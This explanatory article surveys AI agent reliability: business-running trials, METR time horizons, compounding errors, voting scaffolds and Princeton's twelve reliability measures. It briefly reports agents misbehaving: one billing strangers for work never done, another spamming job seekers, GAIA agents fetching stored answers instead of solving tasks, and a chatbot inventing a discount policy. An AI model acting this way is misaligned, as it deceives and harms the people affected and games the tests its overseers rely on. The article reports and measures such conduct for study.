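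Agents with fewer limits have done more damage. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and the goal of making as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had never done, and the researchers cancelled them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times the $360 that the agents spent on real transactions. An agent's business can therefore look profitable simply because someone else pays to run the model.

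The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the rules banned human help and unsolicited messages, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and closed 77 hours later.

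| Model | Sales by all five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable choice, though Andon Labs attributed this more to pessimism than to data. An agent that never opened a business would have lost nothing and beaten all three models. The scoring shares this weakness with τ-bench, where a do-nothing agent can pass some tasks.

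Claude's businesses at least found customers. One, which sold funeral programmes printed the same day, made two sales and lost $503. Three days of trading is too short to show whether such a business could have recovered its costs in a month. A human founder might also have lost money in 77 hours, but the experiment didn't include one with $1,000 and the same rules for comparison.

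## Long tasks: METR's time horizons and accumulating errors

Running a shop takes hundreds of decisions, and the office shop lost money when a few of them went wrong. But if each new model makes fewer mistakes than the last, developers may only have to wait for a reliable one. The best evidence that waiting could work comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete.

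METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. In March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour on software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

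In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who follows these measurements closely, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

An agent that made a fatal mistake every hour or so would almost never finish a 27-hour task. A longer horizon is therefore evidence that agents make fewer serious mistakes or repair more of them. This is the strongest argument that agents become more reliable as they become more capable.

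### From human timings to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The version that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks.

1. **Time people.** METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who need one hour and four hours, that is two hours.
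2. **Run the agent.** The agent attempts each task several times, typically six or eight. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR models the chance of success on a task of length $t$ as
$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$
and chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit each agent's results. A larger $\beta$ means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.
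4. **Read off the length.** At $t = h$ the formula gives 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. It gives 80% where $(t/h)^\beta = 1/4$, so the 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ that is a quarter of $h$, and with $\beta = 0.6$ about a tenth.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

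The time horizons for individual models are rough estimates. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because there were few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the other lengths are estimates. The growth rate is much better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

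### Small chances of error, multiplied

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent and the agent can't repair any of them, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step,

$$0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$$

so an agent that is wrong once in a hundred steps has an even chance of getting through 69 of them. At 99.9% per step, it has an even chance of getting through 693. On a test of single steps, the second agent scores less than one point higher, yet it can do tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

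Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. Tasks don't come in equal steps, so Ord assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, halving with each additional $h$ of task length:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, this gives:

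| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 2 minutes |

These horizons shrink steeply as the required success rate rises, but they stay in proportion to one another. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so does the 99% horizon, which would grow from 23 minutes to an eight-hour day in about 16 months. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80% have grown alike. A developer who needs 99% would have to wait longer than one who needs 50%, but would not have to work on reliability separately.

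### Shorter horizons at 80%

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than they would be if the error rate were constant. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the GPT-5 figures below, and the 80% figure for Opus 4.6 follows from a later METR analysis.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant error rate | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 18 min | about 15 min |
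| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min | 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew almost 13-fold, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, and four models are too few to establish a trend. But if a model had a 50% horizon of 27 hours and its 80% horizon were also about a tenth as long, the 80% horizon would be 2.6 hours rather than 8.7.

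The main reason is probably that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's assumption, each run of a task at GPT-5's 50% horizon has a 50% chance of success, so the agent would pass all six runs of only one such task in 64. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found similar consistency between runs across 26 models. A model's runs of the same task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60%.

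This makes GPT-5 more consistent than an agent with an even chance of passing every run. If GPT-5 passes half its runs on the mixed third, its pass^6 over all these tasks is about 34%, compared with 1.6% for such an agent. A company can learn which kinds of task GPT-5 handles by assigning them repeatedly, but if its tasks are always new, it can't predict which half or so GPT-5 will fail.

Length is also a poor guide to difficulty among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found were about equally hard for the models. If the error rate were constant, an agent that succeeds at 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed at only $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, of half-hour ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

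Some of the shortfall at 80% comes from the curve METR fits. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and the formula gives such failures almost no probability. A few of them flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. As a check, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

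The flat curve is a statistical problem, but the failures that produced it were real. An airline should care more about those failures than about the 12-hour time horizon, because most of its agent's tasks would take a person only a few minutes.

### Disputed figures at 80% and none at 99%

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. An 80% horizon can mean the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds in 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second length is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. Employers need the second figure, since they can't arrange to receive only tasks of average difficulty. The reanalysis put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon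 at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 48 seconds for randomly chosen ones.

METR's researchers replied that their figures were already close to the random-task kind, because they fit the curve to the results of easy and hard tasks together. The critic accepted that METR had not measured the average-task kind, but the two sets of estimates still differed widely. For what was probably Opus 4.5, the reanalysis put the random-task horizon at about 5 minutes, while METR put it at 42. A statistician working with METR had built another statistical model, and its 80% horizons for the leading language models were about twice as long as METR's.

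The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had gone wrong on tasks with estimated lengths. A bad estimate makes a task look unusually hard or easy for its length, which exaggerates the variation in difficulty and shortens the horizon. Nobody in the discussion tested this. Competent analyses of much the same data differ by a factor of ten or more, so an 80% horizon is too uncertain to use as a limit on what an agent is allowed to do.

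METR gives no figure for the 99% horizon. One of the method's main authors at METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, because a less varied set could miss the kind of task the agent fails. Almost all of the tasks would also have to be free of errors. If 2% of them had a wrong answer key, like many of τ-bench's airline tasks, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

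Extending the existing curves doesn't solve the problem, because different curves give very different results. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Assuming a constant error rate, its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes, while METR's formula gives 19 seconds.

The difference changes how long a developer would have to wait for a 99% horizon of eight hours. If a 27-hour model had a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, its 99% horizon would be about 42 seconds. At one doubling every 3.6 months, reaching eight hours would take almost three years instead of 16 months. That is still soon, but it assumes that the trend continues and that it also holds at 99%, where nobody has measured the trend.

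### Work that no program can mark

METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and none involves working with a person over several messages. The time horizon depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to use a computer by looking at its screen. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

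The November update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff rated new AI tests designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on work that is hard to score, so their weakness on these tasks looks more like a lag than a fixed limit.

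Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had presented data on how the company's own researchers used agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). So on OpenAI's real work, agents' success rate was already near 50% for tasks of a few hours, rather than for tasks of 27 hours.

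In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses this data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the leading models of September, 133 times the OpenAI figure.

Most of that difference comes from the extrapolation. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from an index of general benchmark scores, not from runs of METR's tasks, and that figure is about as long as METR's 50% horizon in November. OpenAI's 12 minutes would be 13 times shorter than an 80% horizon of 2.6 hours. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil, which would shorten the horizon further. Even so, a developer who used METR's figures as a guide to ordinary work would expect far too much.

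### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula $p^n$ assumes that a mistake at one step has no effect on the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, they named one or more of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. They scored a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

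Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up histories of the same length but with different error rates. The more errors a history contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models could keep going for longer, but they were just as prone to this effect. Perhaps a program trained to continue text continues a record full of mistakes by making more of them.

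This problem largely disappeared in reasoning models. When they worked through each turn before answering, their accuracy no longer depended on how many errors the history contained, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply. This supports the case for waiting, because a better training method removed one cause of accumulating errors.

But an early mistake affects later steps less in addition than in most long tasks, since the list stays in view and the model can do the next addition correctly even if the running total is wrong. Claudius's notes from the office shop recorded a meeting with security that never took place, and an agent that reasons perfectly from that note will still reach false conclusions. So will the vending-machine agent that thought its delivery had arrived, unless it checks again.

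Checking can also stop errors from accumulating. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps. If it repairs none of them, its chance of having avoided lasting damage falls to 50% after 69 steps. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance reaches 50% after 693 steps. If it repairs only 15%, it gets there after 81 steps. The programming agents that Feng and colleagues tested were near the lower repair rate. After a user reported a fault, they got everything working again within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. However, the agents' own checks had already missed those faults, so they were probably harder than average to repair.

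### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, accepted that a model makes mistakes and built a scaffold that catches them at each step. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. The scaffold works as follows:

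1. **Split the task.** Each call to the model decides a single move. The model sees the general strategy, the current position and the last move, but no longer history, so it has no record of old mistakes to continue.
2. **Discard suspicious replies.** The scaffold throws away replies that are too long or in the wrong format, since these often come from a confused model.
3. **Vote.** It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and then makes that move.

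The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small one without long reasoning, and it solved the whole puzzle without an error.

Voting has such a large effect because a wrong answer must win by several votes, not just appear once. If each reply is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong replies agree, which is the worst case, the right answer is first to lead by $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

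Suppose 0.2% of replies are wrong. Using a single reply per move gives practically no chance of solving the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 1.5%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99%. A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than three million in all.

So a task's length doesn't by itself make a model unreliable. But the puzzle was easy in other ways, because Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the winning strategy and an ordinary program of a few lines can solve it.

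This kind of correction can be used on a real task if the developer can divide the task into small steps in advance, describe everything a step needs in a short text, compare the answers, and delay the action until the vote is over. An airline rebooking 10,000 passengers after a storm could use votes among several model calls to decide whether a fare rule applies to each booking. The same method would work for copying amounts from invoices into a database, and the bank's agent could use it to check whether an account is at least 14 days old.

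Debugging is much less suitable because nobody knows the steps in advance, and each step depends on what earlier repairs revealed. A programming agent can run tests instead, just as a planning agent can submit its plan to an external verifier. Voting would have been little help in deciding whether the office shop should stock tungsten cubes, because sensible replies could differ and there was no agreed answer to check them against.

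Voting also lowers accuracy when a model is usually wrong. If 40% of its replies are right and the wrong ones agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%. On the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed in every run, more votes would not have helped. If an airline's search tool returns one of two matching reservations without indicating that the other exists, every copy of the model receives the same record and can vote unanimously to cancel the wrong flight.

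## Twelve measures of agent reliability from Princeton

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether newer models are necessarily more dependable. If they were, developers could simply follow success rates and time horizons. The researchers scored 15 models on reliability separately from accuracy, their term for the success rate, and concluded that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what their scores measure.

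### What they borrow from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators look at more than a system's average performance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires flight-critical software to execute the same way every time and sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. The FAA's target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours.

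Rabanser and colleagues found the same four concerns in several such industries and adapted them to agents:

- **Consistency:** the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness:** it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or people word a request differently.
- **Predictability:** its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded.
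- **Safety:** it rarely breaks rules, and the damage is small when it does.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. To calculate that, an engineer has to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will meet and how often, and where the permitted conditions end. None of this is settled for agents. A customer can ask an airline's agent for almost anything, and the agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule on the way. So the Princeton researchers did not adopt the engineers' definition. They intended their twelve measures for developers to calculate now, while researchers work on the formal definitions.

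### Consistency and robustness

Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The same task sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | The agent uses different kinds of action from run to run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | It takes its actions in a different order |
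| Consistency | Resources | Its cost, time or number of calls varies |
| Robustness | Faults | It succeeds less often when tools time out or return errors |
| Robustness | Environment | It succeeds less often when field names or data formats change |
| Robustness | Prompt | It succeeds less often when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Its stated confidence differs from how often it succeeds |
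| Predictability | Discrimination | It is no more confident about its successes than its failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Its confidence is far from the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | It breaks rules in more of its tasks |
| Safety | Harm | The violations are more severe |

For outcome consistency, the testers run each task several times and record the share $p$ of runs that succeed. They give the task a score of

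$$(2p - 1)^2$$

and average these scores over all tasks.

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Of the two agents that averaged 75% on four tasks, the one that always solves the same three tasks scores 1, while the one that solves every task three times in four scores $(2 \times 0.75 - 1)^2 = 0.25$.

Four readers independently reported a mistake in the preprint's formula. It gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored no better than one that succeeded in three. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04. But it describes only the runs that took place, so it scores an erratic agent too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that should score 0.25 would average 0.40, because it sometimes succeeds five times in a row by luck.

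The two measures of actions compare pairs of runs, one by the mix of actions and the other by their order. Suppose an agent searches the bookings, searches the flights and changes the booking, and in another run does the two searches in the opposite order. The mix is the same, so the first score is 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 1 − 2/3, or one third. The resource score falls as resource use varies more around its average. If the standard deviation is half the average, the score is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61.

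Each robustness measure is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 60% to 48% when customers reword their requests scores 0.8 for prompt robustness.

### Confidence and harm

To measure calibration, the testers ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded and sort the answers into bins. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, with average confidence $\bar c_b$ and a share $\bar y_b$ of successes, then

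$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b \rvert$$

Good calibration by itself doesn't reveal which tasks went wrong. Discrimination does, as it is the share of pairs, each made up of one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident about the success. The Brier score combines the two. With $c_i$ as the confidence on task $i$, and $y_i$ as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

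$$P_{\text{brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Three imaginary agents that each succeed at 75% of their tasks show the difference.

| What the agent states | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 1.00 | none | 0.81 |
| 95% on every task | 0.80 | none | 0.77 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.89 | perfect | 0.98 |

The agent in the first row is better calibrated, but an airline's staff would have to check all of its cases or none. With the last agent, they could check only the cases where its confidence is below 50%.

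The agent gives its confidence after it has finished the task, which is early enough to catch a wrong refund before the customer spends it, but too late if the agent has given up the last seat on a flight.

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that people travelling to a funeral could claim a discount after the trip. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues argue that calibration tests would have exposed this kind of overconfidence. That is plausible, provided the tests included questions about such fares.

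For safety, a language model reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks without a violation. Each task with one gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its worst violation, and harm, $S_{\text{harm}}$, is 1 minus the average of these severities. The combined score is

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

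The product is the chance of a violation times its average severity, a definition of risk that engineers have used since 1981. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a grave violation in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues are wary of such averaging and leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the mean of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They treat any decline in safety as a separate warning.

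### How they tested 15 models

The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They worked on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors and on 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. GAIA questions have short, checkable answers, but finding them can require web searches, calculations and reading several kinds of file. People typically get more than 90% right.

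The protocol goes as follows:

1. **Repeat.** The agent attempts each task five times. Where a model has a temperature setting, it is 0, which should make the runs as similar as possible.
2. **Reword.** GPT-4o writes five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
3. **Inject faults.** Each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout or a server error.
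4. **Change the environment.** Tools return the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00".
5. **Ask for confidence.** After each task, the agent rates its chance of being right from 0 to 100.
6. **Look for violations.** GPT-4o checks the record against rules for that test, such as charging the right amount and verifying the customer's identity.

According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers fixed faults in the GAIA scaffold before the final version. Agents could reach a directory that contained the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that host them. An agent that looks up the answers can seem both accurate and dependable. A missing software package also made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

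### Two years of results

The table shows the average over both tests for three of the models. The GPT-5.2 scores are from runs without the medium reasoning setting, which the researchers tested separately.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 46.7% | 71.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
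| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Accuracy more than quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, while consistency did not change. About nine tenths of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability.

Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.79 for its mix of actions and 0.67 for their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA, where Claude and Gemini models took many more actions on hard questions.

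Rewording requests reduced agents' success more than breaking their tools did. In Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, prompt robustness ranges from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive agent lost about a third of its successes when the questions were reworded to read like hurried messages. The effect was smaller on τ-bench for most of the leading models. This may be because an airline's agent has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may start a different search. Some of the loss could also come from rewordings that left out a detail, since Rabanser and colleagues don't mention having people check the reworded questions.

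Most agents scored close to 1 for handling faults, but the test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the real code does the same, only about a tenth of the faults ($0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$) reach the agent, which is about 2% of all calls instead of 20%. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents would cope if the airline's booking system went down.

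Calibration improved clearly in recent models, with Claude models doing best. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, did not improve as much. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had better calibration than GPT-5.2 (0.88 against 0.81) but slightly worse discrimination (0.76 against 0.80). On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved with newer models, but discarding the cases in which agents were least confident raised most agents' accuracy no more than discarding cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these agents, an airline would therefore gain little by sending low-confidence cases to its staff.

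Violations became much rarer. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 in about 6%. The most common violation across all models was a wrong amount of money, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid. Rabanser and colleagues say that most violations were of low or moderate severity. But GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, and a medium violation scores 0.5, so at least one must have been of high severity.

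Errors in the tests can hide such progress. On the full set of 50 airline tasks, nearly all agents looked less predictable and less safe than on the 26 sound ones. An agent that is confident and correct will look overconfident if its answer is marked wrong.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The flat consistency scores are the strongest evidence for the lag, but they depend on giving a perfect score to tasks the agent fails every time. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it in four runs out of five, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.36, even though most customers would say the agent had improved.

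Princeton's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give accuracies of 79.5%, 60.3% and 20.5%. These match 62, 47 and 16 successes out of 78, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives any of these percentages. The results therefore seem to come from three runs per task, although the protocol calls for five.

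| Airline tasks, out of 26 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Mixed results | 6 | 5 |
| Failed every time | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |

GPT-5.5 dependably solved about six more tasks than GPT-5.2, a gain at least as large as its gain in accuracy. Outcome consistency barely changed because GPT-5.2 had dependably failed most of those tasks. A single task with mixed results accounts for the 0.03 difference between the two models' scores.

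The results on GAIA are similar. Outcome consistency was 0.58 for GPT-5.2 and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, but combined with the models' accuracies, these scores imply that the chance of solving the same question twice in a row was roughly a fifth for GPT-5.2 and roughly a half for GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 for consistency but answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly. An agent with that accuracy cannot score below 0.55, however erratic it is.

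It still makes sense to count dependable failures, because the airline can hand such tasks to its staff, as with the infant bookings. But pass^k, which counts only successes, is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often customers will get what they need. In Sierra's bank test, pass^4 grew faster than the success rate.

Another problem with the overall score is that predictability rises almost automatically with accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a calibration score and a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so both scores rise when it succeeds more often, even though its stated confidence hasn't changed. GPT-5.5 has a calibration score of 0.89 at 71.1% accuracy, above the 0.711 that such an agent would get, so the improvement is not only an artefact.

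Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the more accurate agents are nearly always more reliable overall, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two scores. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the claim that reliability is independent of capability. Reliability still lags in that its score rises by only about 0.026 for every 10 points of accuracy, but this is partly because even the weakest agent scores 0.69, which leaves less room to improve. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy covered 65% of the distance to a perfect score and reliability covered 48%.

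Rabanser and colleagues accept that measuring reliability would be redundant for an agent with 100% accuracy, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim certainty. But they point out that current agents are far from that, and that researchers keep writing harder tests. Until then, agents with equal accuracy can fail in different ways, as the two agents at 75% do. Conversely, the tracker lists two agents that both score 0.76 for reliability, though their accuracies are 27.6% and 46.7%. The weaker agent is more consistent and the stronger one is better calibrated, which success rates alone wouldn't reveal.

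No newer results settle the matter. In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, and the researchers had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 or any GPT-6 model. They report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's 0.79 is well above the table's 0.72 for GPT-5.2, so they were presumably comparing it with GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning.

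### Different routes to the same result

An agent scores lower on two of the measures if it solves a task through different actions each time. Such variety can be useful. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants it, and an agent that can try another route may cope better with an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the two measures out where variety is welcome, but they include them by default because an auditor can more easily check an agent that always works the same way. Leaving them out hardly affects the main finding. GPT-5.5's consistency stays at about 0.72, and Claude 3 Haiku's rises from 0.72 to 0.75.

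Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, offer a better way to decide whether a difference in an agent's actions matters. They measure how much the actions vary when the agent repeats the same task, and how much they vary between the original task and a reworded version. If the second variation is no larger than the first, the rewording had no effect beyond the usual randomness. The Princeton measures can't show this, because they compare actions only between repeated runs of the same task and compare only success rates when something changes.

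For final results, Raj and colleagues use the share of pairs of runs that agree. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, two runs of the same task agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \frac{1 + (2p-1)^2}{2}$$

so their score contains the same information as Princeton's outcome consistency on a different scale. The erratic agent gets 0.625 instead of 0.25. Raj and colleagues found values of 0.75 to 0.90 when they reworded requests, which is about 0.5 to 0.8 on the Princeton scale.

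They also test statistically whether an agent is perfectly consistent, meaning that all pairs agree. The test has little practical use, since one disagreement disproves perfect consistency and nobody expects an agent to achieve it. A developer needs to know how far an agent falls short and how certain that estimate is, which the score and its standard error already provide.

The experiments are more useful than the test. Raj and colleagues ran two agents, GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex and Kimi-K2 in a scaffold called OpenHands, on software repairs, data processing and tool calls. When the agent had to fetch the description of a software fault from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt, Kimi-K2 repaired only 25% of the faults. It used almost the same mix of actions as before (0.93) but in a different order (0.55). When asked to write tool calls in XML instead of the more common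 JSON, it succeeded in 0.1% of tasks because it kept mismatching tags and leaving out brackets.

In the Princeton tests, nearly every agent coped with changes to data formats. The XML result is consistent with this, because the Princeton tests reformatted what the agent read, while Raj and colleagues changed the format it had to write. But a robustness score covers only the changes the testers tried. An airline that plans to replace its booking software should test its agent on the new version, even if the agent scored well for robustness on the old one.

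Raj and colleagues also weighted the last steps of a run more heavily than the first. With Codex on the issue-tracker tasks, this raised the score for order from 0.58 to 0.74, so its runs differed mostly at the beginning, while it was gathering information. With OpenHands on one set of data-processing tasks, the score fell from 0.43 to 0.36, so its runs still differed when it was putting the results together. Similarly, an agent helping the customer with the Denver meeting can look up the fare rules and the free seats in either order, but it must get the customer's consent before it changes the booking.

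### Two tests, one scaffold and a model as judge

GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. Because the two scores differ so much, a developer can't assume that either would hold in a bank or a hospital. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two tests cover only a small part of what agents do, and recommend tests that generate new variations of each task.

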